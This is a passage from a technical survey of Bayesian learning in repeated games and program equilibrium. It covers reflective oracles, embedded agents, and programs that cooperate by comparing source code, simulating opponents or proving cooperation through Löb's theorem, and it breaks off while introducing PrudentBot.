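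Matching Pennies remains difficult under Norman's approach, but there are some positive results for players who do not optimize exactly. Norman reports that in 2015 Noguchi found priors that lead players to an approximate equilibrium in any finite game with slightly perturbed payoffs. The result holds under a condition on complexity and if players' choices are nearly optimal and vary smoothly. Foster and Young's argument does not apply to such players, because it requires a player to choose one action with certainty whenever its expected payoff is even slightly higher.

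## Reflective-oracle solutions to the grain-of-truth problem

Applying Kalai and Lehrer's theorem widely requires a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how adding missing best responses can make further additions necessary. Suppose the first player's best response is missing from the second player's prior. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs, and so may change the second player's best response. The new response may be missing from the first player's prior, and adding it there may change the first player's best response again. The class therefore needs to be a fixed point, meaning that it requires no such additions.

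### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues build such a class from all the programs that can toss coins and query one particular reflective oracle. Each program reads the history of play and outputs an action. Some programs never output an action, but the oracle divides any missing probability between the actions. Another program can then find the completed probabilities by binary search, querying the oracle on whether the probability of a given action is above 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Every program therefore defines a strategy, and these strategies include every computable one.

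The best responses are in the class for three reasons:

1. A program with the oracle can compute a weighted average of the predictions of all the programs on the list.
2. It can calculate the expected payoff of each action to any desired precision, because discounting makes the distant future negligible.
3. It can then choose between two actions with a single query to the oracle, as in one-shot games.

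In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, adding tit-for-tat to a small class of strategies produced a best response outside the class. That can't happen when the class contains every program with access to the same reflective oracle, because the more complicated response is also such a program.

### Kalai and Lehrer's own problem

In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution for known games. Its main theorem concerned a different kind of player, in games whose rules the players don't know. For known games, it gave no proof and did not construct the required class of strategies. It also said that players must know their opponents are Bayesian, although they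 don't need to.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires each player to have separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, whereas the 2016 paper used a mixture of environments, each combining the game and the other players. Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a single strategy, ζ, that represents uncertainty over all strategies in the class and also belongs to the class. ζ dominates the class, meaning that for every strategy π in it there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it.

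If the prior weights add up to one and a program can compute them to any precision, an ordinary weighted average is enough. But priors that favour simple programs often have weights that a program can approximate only from below, and that add up to less than one. To predict the next move, a player divides the probability of the history including that move by the probability of the history so far. If the divisor might still turn out to be larger, the player can't safely put a lower bound on the result. The solution is a program Q that refers to itself:

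1. Q obtains its own text, which the recursion theorem allows.
2. Q uses the oracle to find the probability that its own completed strategy gives to the moves so far. It does this by binary search, without running itself.
3. Q uses this probability as the divisor and outputs each possible next move with the resulting probability.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the oracle divides the remainder between the moves. The completed strategy is ζ.

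As a simplified example, suppose the prior contains only "always heads", with weight 0.5, and tossing a fair coin, with weight 0.3. In the first round, Q outputs heads with probability 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and tails with probability 0.15. Suppose the oracle assigns the missing 0.2 to heads, so ζ gives heads a probability of 0.85. After a first head, Q outputs heads again with probability (0.5 + 0.075)/0.85, or about 0.68. So ζ gives two heads in a row a probability of at least 0.85 × 0.575/0.85 = 0.575, which is the combined contribution of the two strategies. The divisor cancels, so this bound holds however the oracle assigns the missing probability.

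In the rest of the proof, each player knows the game, uses ζ to model each opponent and plays a best response, which is in the class. Since ζ dominates the class, it gives a grain of truth to the opponents' best responses. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that in any computable repeated game, with probability one, play eventually becomes and remains close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

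In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future will eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because Bayesian players never need to randomize. The players in the theorem randomize only when the oracle does, at an exact tie.

### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

The reflective-oracle class meets three of Nachbar's four conflicting conditions: players learn to predict each other, simple modifications of a strategy stay in the class, and best responses are available. It violates the fourth, purity, because for some randomizing strategies the class contains no deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomizing one might make.

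Wyeth and colleagues show this with a diagonal argument. In round t, their strategy queries the oracle about whether program t on the list is more likely than not to play heads, then plays the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore makes at least one move that has probability zero under this strategy. The strategy is itself on the list, say as program k. In round k, it reverses the oracle's answer about itself, as the program L did earlier, so the oracle has to answer at random.

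Nachbar's proof relies on a deterministic counterpart to a player's strategy, whose moves an "evil twin" can predict and reverse. If a strategy randomizes, an opponent can use the reflective oracle to find the probability of each move, but it can't predict the outcome of each random choice.

The convergence theorem covers only games whose payoffs a program with a given oracle can compute. Under Foster and Young's random changes to the payoffs, such games have a total probability of zero, so the two results are compatible. This also limits the convergence theorem, though it still covers every game whose payoffs are rational numbers.

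Wyeth and colleagues add that Foster and Young's argument fails for these games because exact ties need not be coincidences. The players' priors include programs that don't always give an answer. The oracle completes these programs, so it can adjust the priors to give two actions exactly the same expected payoff. In Foster and Young's model, a player's predictions can't depend on the opponent's private payoffs, but a reflective oracle's answers must be consistent with both players' programs, which contain their payoffs. The oracle thus partly coordinates the players' beliefs before they have observed anything.

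### When the players do not know the game

In the main theorem of Leike and colleagues, players need not know the rules, their own payoffs or even that other players exist. The game may be one endless sequence of changing situations. Each player sees only their own actions and the observation and reward that follow each one.

Bayesian players can fail in this setting even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players unknowingly play Matching Pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Both players have a "dogmatic" prior, which assigns a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if they deviate from their current strategy. Neither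 deviates, so neither learns that this belief is false. The second player could not hold this belief if it knew the game, because tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

Thompson sampling solves this problem. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were certain, and then draws again. The player must keep each hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all of the future that matters to them. If each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, for example, the first 44 rounds carry 99 per cent of the total weight. In Matching Pennies, the second player will sometimes draw the hypothesis that the opponent is merely repeating a pattern, and will play against that pattern. When the feared penalty doesn't follow, the player learns that it doesn't exist.

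If all players use Thompson sampling over the reflective-oracle class, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches one for any ε above zero. The Thompson sampling strategies are also in the class if the prior weights sum to one and a program with the oracle can compute those weights to any precision.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for known repeated games. It allows occasional lapses however long the game has lasted, and players may respond badly in situations that never arise. It also doesn't rule out experiments that do permanent damage, because it covers only how well a strategy does from the current point onward. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, a player may defect as an experiment and then respond optimally to permanent retaliation.

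### Speed and computability

Neither theorem gives a time by which the players will be near equilibrium. A grain of truth limits the total prediction error, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this limit is proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth. If there are two actions and the opponent's program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, errors of 0.1 or more occur in at most about 35,000 rounds on average. But these errors can come at any time. A short program can play heads for a billion rounds and then switch to tails, so a long run of accurate predictions doesn't prove that learning is over.

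All the strategies in the class are limit-computable if the players share a suitable oracle. Wyeth and colleagues therefore say that a computer can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. However, a program that has to move now must act on its current approximation, and the convergence theorems don't cover players who do this. The theorems also assume a common oracle, which is hard to justify for separate players.

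### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans infinitely far ahead. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It has beliefs about which strategy it is following and chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted. Each choice may improve on the predicted behaviour. As its predictions incorporate these improvements, Self-AIXI should come to act like an agent that plans fully.

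This requires the agent's strategy to belong to the class that its beliefs cover, but Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective-oracle class works, with ζ as the agent's model of itself. Convergence to full planning also requires, roughly, that taking an unexpected action does not make the agent's predicted later behaviour much worse relative to the best it could do. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has proved this condition for any class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the condition fails for a standard prior favouring simple hypotheses, and avoids relying on it by letting agents plan further ahead over time.

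Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team at Google, combines them. Its "embedded" agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's own strategy along with everything else, including other agents, so they learn from their own actions as well as from what they observe. If an agent thinks its opponent may be a copy of itself, its own choice is evidence about what the opponent will choose.

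The agents act on this evidence by following evidential decision theory, choosing the action with the highest expected payoff given that they take it. The earlier reflective-oracle agents followed causal decision theory and so defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The Google team shows how to give embedded agents a grain of truth, either with reflective oracles or with a new oracle the team designed for a single universal predictor. The new oracle leaves out the missing probability of programs that never answer. The tradeoff is that all agents must share a prior as well as an oracle, and they can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can't plan infinitely far ahead.

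### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two copies of an embedded agent repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2, and mutual defection earns each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. The agents don't know that they are copies. Each assigns probability α to the opponent having exactly the same deterministic strategy as its own, and 1 − α to the opponent's strategy being drawn independently from a prior.

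Let q be the agent's current probability that the opponent is a copy. The opponent's probability of cooperating is exactly q higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects. The opponent's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's payoff, while the agent's own defection adds 1 whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore cooperates when 2q is greater than 1, that is, when q is above one half.

The copies follow the same deterministic rule, so they always make the same move, and each round of agreement raises q. After k rounds of mutual defection, q = α/(α + (1 − α)m), where m is the prior probability that an independently drawn strategy would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose α is 0.1, "always defect" has a prior probability of 0.05, and half of the remaining strategies are ruled out each round.

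| Rounds of mutual defection | m | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 |

The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 0.04, q could never rise above about 0.45, so they would defect forever. With these numbers, eventual cooperation requires α above about 0.048. A different kind of opponent can exploit the agent for only one round, because once their actions differ, the agent knows that the opponent isn't a copy and defects from then on.

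The Google team uses Occam's razor to argue for a high α. Describing two identical agents takes about half as much text as describing two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions should favour copies. But "always defect" also has a very short description, and the more probable it is, the higher α has to be for copies to cooperate, so Occam's razor makes their cooperation more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

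A causal decision theorist would object that the opponent's current move is already fixed in every universe the agent considers possible. Defecting would earn the agent 1 more in each, so a causal agent with the same beliefs would defect in every round. The new result therefore depends on the decision theory as well as on better prediction. Its defenders can point out that evidential copies earn 2 per round once they cooperate, while causal copies earn 1.

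An ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate if it thinks its environment might copy its actions. But it would then wrongly believe that its cooperation causes the opponent to cooperate.

### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, including beliefs about what the player's actions reveal about others. These beliefs must also assign the correct probabilities to what happens. In known repeated games, embedded agents that plan optimally converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind if their priors contain a grain of truth and do not rule out any finite history. If the players think their actions reveal nothing about one another, play follows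 the same course as in some Nash equilibrium.

The definition needs a rule for actions that a player is certain not to take. Suppose two copies are certain to cooperate. We can treat this certainty as the limit of beliefs that give probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and δ to mutual defection, as δ shrinks to zero. A player who considers defecting then expects the opponent to defect too, so cooperation is the best response. But we could instead give probability δ to the player defecting while the opponent cooperates. The player would then expect to earn 3 by defecting, and cooperation would no longer be a best response. Both versions fit everything the players observe as long as they keep cooperating, so they can't learn from experience which is right.

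An embedded equilibrium addresses this by giving all players a common rule for evaluating such deviations. The rule could reflect genetic kinship, for example, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under some rule, and so is mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents know the repeated game and share a prior, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The common rule still has to come from outside the game, and whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on that rule.

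If players also have to learn their rewards, the subjective version rules out almost nothing. The Google team proves that any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, and that the same holds for the corresponding subjective version of Nash equilibrium. As with dogmatic priors, players can believe that any change of strategy would be disastrous and never find out otherwise. Players who converge to such an equilibrium therefore predict correctly what will happen, but may still do badly.

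## Programs that cooperate by comparing or running source code

Embedded agents have to infer from repeated play whether an opponent is a copy of themselves. A program that can read its opponent's source code can check this before making a move. It can then follow a very simple rule in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
If the opponent's text is identical to this text, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
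```

Several people found this program independently. The economist R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished article in 1984. Howard arrived at the same program in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's result just before publication. Rubinstein discussed it in 1998, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) extended the idea to other games. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses that player's move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

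Rubinstein noted that two copies of this program are in equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, players who both submit it earn 3 each. If one switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so access to source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The program needs access to its own text, which it can get by quining. Howard wrote a version in English and a 37-line test for self-recognition in BASIC. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of the exact-copy program and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns each 1, so every exact-copy program scores 13 and every defector scores 9.

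Howard argued that the programs need only compare the part of their code that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and can differ in everything else. He was replying to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, so there is no game between them. It is even possible to write two different programs that each recognize the other but not themselves.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

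In game theory, a "folk theorem" describes all the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's version applies to any finite game with any number of players. It uses each player's threat point, the most that player can earn when all the others use mixed strategies to keep that player's payoff low, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by choosing independent mixed strategies and each player gets at least their threat point.

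To sustain such payoffs, all players submit the same text. It lists the strategy that each player should follow and, for each player, the strategies with which the others would punish that player. Each program also knows which player it is acting for. It then does the following:

1. It compares its own text with each of the other programs in turn.
2. If it finds a different text, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted it.
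3. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed combination.

A player who deviates alone therefore gets no more than their threat point. An equilibrium also cannot give a player less than this, because programs in Tennenholtz's language can check only whether two texts are the same. The other programs respond in the same way to every text that matches none of theirs, so a player can submit such a text and have it play a best response. The language has no loops, so every program halts.

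The theorem also allows unequal outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other defects half the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. This is a program equilibrium because both payoffs are above the threat point of 1. The theorem doesn't determine which program text the players would settle on. In Matching Pennies it adds no new payoffs, since each player's threat point is one half and the payoffs always sum to 1.

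### Conditional commitments

Some good outcomes require players to coordinate their random choices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, gives the example of two firms that can each enter a market or stay out. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and nothing if it stays out. If a coin toss decided which firm entered, each would earn 5 on average. If the firms randomize independently, they sometimes both enter or both stay out, and when their average earnings are equal, each earns at most about 2.8.

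The published version, *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), proves that two players can reach every such coordinated outcome in which neither gets less than their threat point. The players do this by randomizing over which program to submit. In a simple version for the two firms, each tosses a coin and writes 0 or 1 in its program. The programs read both numbers, and the first firm enters if they match, while the second enters if they differ. Neither firm can change the odds, because the other's number is random. If one firm submits any other kind of program, the other firm's program enters the market, so the deviating firm gets a payoff of at most 1.

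The theorem covers conditional commitments in general, including contracts and instructions to agents. Such commitments can be circular. In the working paper's example, two shops each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, rather than on the resulting action, solves this problem. If each shop undercuts the competitor's *advertised* price, both sell at $450. Commitment is also voluntary, since each player can choose to play the original game without committing.

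### Computation time and contracts

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008; conference proceedings 2009) allows programs with loops but multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program runs and δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets nothing.

In Fortnow's equilibrium, each program checks whether its opponent's source code has the agreed form. If it doesn't, the program runs that code to find the opponent's move, then makes the move that hurts the opponent most. A deviating program can't avoid this punishment by running the punishing program in turn, because the deviating program would then never halt.

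This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's because the punishing program can respond to the opponent's move. In Matching Pennies, a player who deviates loses every time instead of half the time, so the same construction can sustain an agreement under which the first player wins nine times out of ten. The harsher punishment relies on Fortnow's rule that programs can't randomize, although players may choose their programs at random. If a program could toss a coin after being read, it could win half the time whatever the opponent did.

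Fortnow also finds an equilibrium in a game that has none in ordinary play. Each player names a whole number, the larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. Whatever one player does, the other can do better by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both players submit a program that names 1 if the opponent's program has an agreed form. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher. Both players then earn almost 50, and a player who switches to a program without the agreed form gets nothing.

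Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes (2012) studied contracts that refer to each other. As Fortnow describes their model, each player's contract is a formula of arithmetic that can refer to the Gödel numbers of both contracts, and similar folk theorems hold even with more than two players. A formula has a definite truth value even if no program can compute it, so the contracts can't loop forever. But by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can evaluate every other formula, so a contract, unlike a program, can't simply prescribe the same action as whatever contract it meets.

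### A changed comment line

Suppose two players agree to submit the exact-copy program, but one adds a comment, a line for human readers that the computer ignores. The texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player earns 1. Howard had already pointed out that a few extra spaces would do the same. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives another example, in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate".

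The players could agree to ignore comments and spaces, but they can't anticipate every rewording, and no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Filan adds that the two versions in Oesterheld's example behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other. This makes it hard to define which differences a good program should overlook. Oesterheld acknowledges that researchers use "robustness" intuitively and have not formalized it as a solution concept like Nash equilibrium.

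The weakness matters less if the players can agree beforehand on an exact program text. It is serious if they write their programs separately, particularly if those programs also have to do other things.

### Running the opponent's program

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result isn't affected by how the opponent's code is worded, but two such programs run each other forever. Howard considered a case where one computer is faster, so its program could run the slower program to the end and copy its move. The slower program would then do best to cooperate, since it would earn 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. This doesn't help two programs that are equally fast.

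Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop with a small random chance of stopping:

```
With probability ε, cooperate.
Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one
and copy its action.
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first player's program will probably run the second player's, which will probably run the first player's again, and so on. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so a chain contains 1/ε = 20 runs on average. It exceeds 100 runs about 0.6 per cent of the time, and it ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies that action, so both players always cooperate.

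The small chance ε of unconditional cooperation also determines which fixed point the programs reach. When two of Garrabrant's true FairBots meet, any shared probability of cooperation is consistent. When the programs instead cooperate unconditionally with probability ε, the shared probability p must satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = 1 for any ε > 0.

To see when the programs are in equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that defects against Oesterheld's with probability q. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a player's own defection always adds 1 to that player's payoff, and the opponent's defection always subtracts 3. The expected gain from switching is therefore

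q − 3(1 − ε)q = (3ε − 2)q.

Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this is zero or negative when ε is at most 2/3. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.05 earns 0.95 on average, slightly less than the 1 it could have earned by defecting. The defector earns 1.15, far less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

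The calculation assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the difference might cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game. In Oesterheld's model, a program cannot tell the difference because it receives the same input in both cases.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with each simulation acting as the previous round of an imaginary repeated game. Other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs for two-player games in the same way. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs of cooperation, but not with the exact-copy program, which defects against any program whose source code differs from its own.

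### Simulation with three or more players

With more than two players, the method may never halt. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers three programs that each stop with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. Each simulation can then start two more. Let h be the probability that a program eventually halts. A program halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below one half, the probability of halting is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 per cent when ε = 0.05.

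Running just one of the other players' programs, chosen at random, is enough to sustain cooperation in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including themselves, while a defector keeps 2. Suppose one player switches to a program that defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that each of the others defects as a result. When one of the others runs another player's program, it is equally likely to run the switched program or the third player's, so p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). A player gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each other player who defects. Switching therefore gains nothing on average as long as q is at most 2p, which holds when ε is at most 1/3.

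This method can fail if the players need to know who defected first. In one of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish one of them only by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may only have been retaliating against player 3. Punishing player 2 would then reward player 3, who defected first.

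Cooper and colleagues solve this by having programs control the random numbers that their simulations receive. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many come before the first one below ε. At step 0, the program acts immediately. At a later step, it simulates all the programs at earlier steps by removing one or more numbers from the start of the sequence. The simulations must therefore end, and they give the program a whole history of moves in which it can find the first defection. In the example, everyone cooperates in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. The programs must store and reuse simulation results, since otherwise their expected running time is infinite for small ε.

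If all players share a random sequence, their programs are at the same time step and see the same history. For such programs, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that covers every outcome in which each player gets more than their threat point, including outcomes that require coordinated randomization. Without shared randomness, they prove a folk theorem only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from every player's action.

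The programs with time steps then can't sustain even some simple two-player outcomes. Suppose the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can keep all $6 or return $4. The programs with time steps can't sustain the outcome in which the first player always sends the money and the second always returns $4, but other simulation programs can. The second player submits a program that always returns $4, and the first player's program runs it twice, sending the money only if it returns $4 both times. With only one run, a second player who kept everything a quarter of the time would earn 0.75 × $3 = $2.25 on average, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4. With two independent runs, a second player who sometimes keeps everything earns less than $2 on average, however often they do it.

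### What simulation cannot enforce

Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show that simulation can't always replace text comparison. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, the defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get the gold.
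- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

If the first or second pirate defects, the other two can limit that pirate to 9 only if they both hire lawyers. If the third defects, the other two can leave that pirate with nothing by also defecting. Tennenholtz's programs can therefore sustain cooperation by comparing texts, and simulation programs can do so with shared randomness.

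Without shared randomness, the programs with time steps can't sustain cooperation. The first pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays fixed throughout any one set of simulations. Another pirate therefore sees the first pirate either defect at every step or never defect. The other two pirates run their simulations with separate random numbers, so each sees defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. The probability that both hire lawyers is only 9/16, and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still earns about 10.66, and either amount is more than the 10 from cooperating.

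The problem extends to all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, as long as they don't punish opponents by failing to halt. In effect, each such program has a random time step and can respond only to what the others would do at earlier steps. Suppose t is the latest step that the first pirate's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and the first pirate defects at t and all later steps. To deter this, the second pirate's program must reach step t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But the second pirate could then defect from step t + 1 onward, and to deter that, the first pirate's program would have to go further still at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

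Simulation without shared randomness is therefore less sensitive than text comparison to how a program is written, but it can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Exactly which outcomes it can sustain is still an open question.

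## Programs that cooperate by proof

A program can also predict its opponent by reasoning about the opponent's code, without comparing texts or running anything. Two groups developed this idea separately. In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) wanted to replace Tennenholtz's comparison of texts with a comparison of behaviour. No algorithm can compare behaviour for all programs, so they restricted players to small decision trees whose branches have conditions on the players' actions, such as "the other player cooperates". Model checking, a standard technique for verifying software, can then determine whether a given outcome satisfies all the conditions.

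They call an outcome coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition for taking it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the number of coherent outcomes can be anything from none to four:

| First player cooperates if and only if | Second player cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| the second cooperates | the first defects | None |
| (always) | the first cooperates | Both cooperate |
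| the second cooperates | the first cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | Both cooperate, both defect, or only the second cooperates |
| the first cooperates | the second cooperates | All four |

The top row is Matching Pennies again, with one player copying and the other reversing. Exactly one outcome is coherent if no decision depends on itself through a chain of conditions, as when players respond only to past moves. But if both players say "I will cooperate if you will" about the same round, their conditions are circular, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible. Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

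Van der Hoek and colleagues don't see the varying number of outcomes as a flaw, since a game can also have no equilibrium or several. But a program has to make a move, and Barasz and colleagues object that this approach doesn't give the players an algorithm when there are several consistent outcomes or none.

### Slepnev's puzzles

The other group worked on LessWrong, where Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, described a program in the post *AI cooperation in practice*. The program checks every proof up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that the program itself will return 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Slepnev asked what the program would return.

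The program certainly halts, because it never runs itself and only checks mechanically whether each text in a finite list is a valid proof. Some commenters had expected an infinite regress, in which the program would need to know its output before it could compute it. The difficulty is that both outputs look consistent. If there is a short enough proof that the program returns 1, it returns 1, and if there is none, it returns 0.

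In a harder puzzle, two programs could read each other's code, and each returned 1 if it found a proof that both would return the same value. Slepnev thought the answer was 1 in both puzzles, but warned that he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days. He was right, provided the limits on proof length are high enough.

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) describes how this led to the paper by Barasz and colleagues. In 2012 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire designed a proof-searching program called Masquerade. Slepnev pointed out that it failed because of Löb's theorem, and LaVictoire fixed it by making it use several formal systems. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, participants simplified Masquerade into the programs described below.

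### Löb's theorem

Let S be Peano Arithmetic or a stronger formal system, and let □φ be the statement that S proves φ. Löb's theorem is that if S proves "□φ implies φ", then S proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "□φ implies φ" only when it also proves φ. This is surprising because the implication means only that φ is true if S proves it, and one might expect S to prove that for every φ. Gödel's second theorem follows when φ is a contradiction. "□φ implies φ" then amounts to "S is consistent", so if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

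The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- **Checking.** If S proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- **Combining.** S proves that if "φ implies ψ" and φ are both provable, so is ψ.
- **Checking from inside.** S proves that if φ is provable, then □φ is provable too.

Suppose S proves "□φ implies φ". The diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ that is equivalent in S to "if ψ is provable, then φ". The following argument then works in S.

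1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then φ" is provable, since it is equivalent to ψ.
2. It is also provable that ψ is provable, by checking from inside.
3. Combining these, φ is provable.
4. Since □φ implies φ, φ is true.
5. This establishes "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So S has proved ψ.
6. By checking, S also proves that ψ is provable. With step 5, this gives φ.

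In Slepnev's first puzzle, let φ be "the program returns 1". The program returns 1 if it finds a proof of φ, so S can prove "□φ implies φ" from the program's code. If we ignore the length limit for now, Löb's theorem shows that φ is provable, so the program finds a proof and returns 1. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem appears so often in MIRI's research because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

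### Cooperation between two FairBots

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to a program called FairBot:

```
If Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates
with this program, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

Suppose two players write FairBot separately, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

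1. From the two programs' code, Peano Arithmetic proves that □B implies A and □A implies B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both A and B are then true. So Peano Arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so extra comments or spaces in their code make no difference. The two FairBots can use different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything provable in some suitable common system.

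The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Mutual defection, which looked equally consistent beforehand, results if the rule is reversed. A program with the reversed rule defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program satisfy the same four steps, with A and B as statements about defection, so they prove that they will both defect.

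### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. This earns 3, although FairBot could have earned 4 by defecting. At the 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

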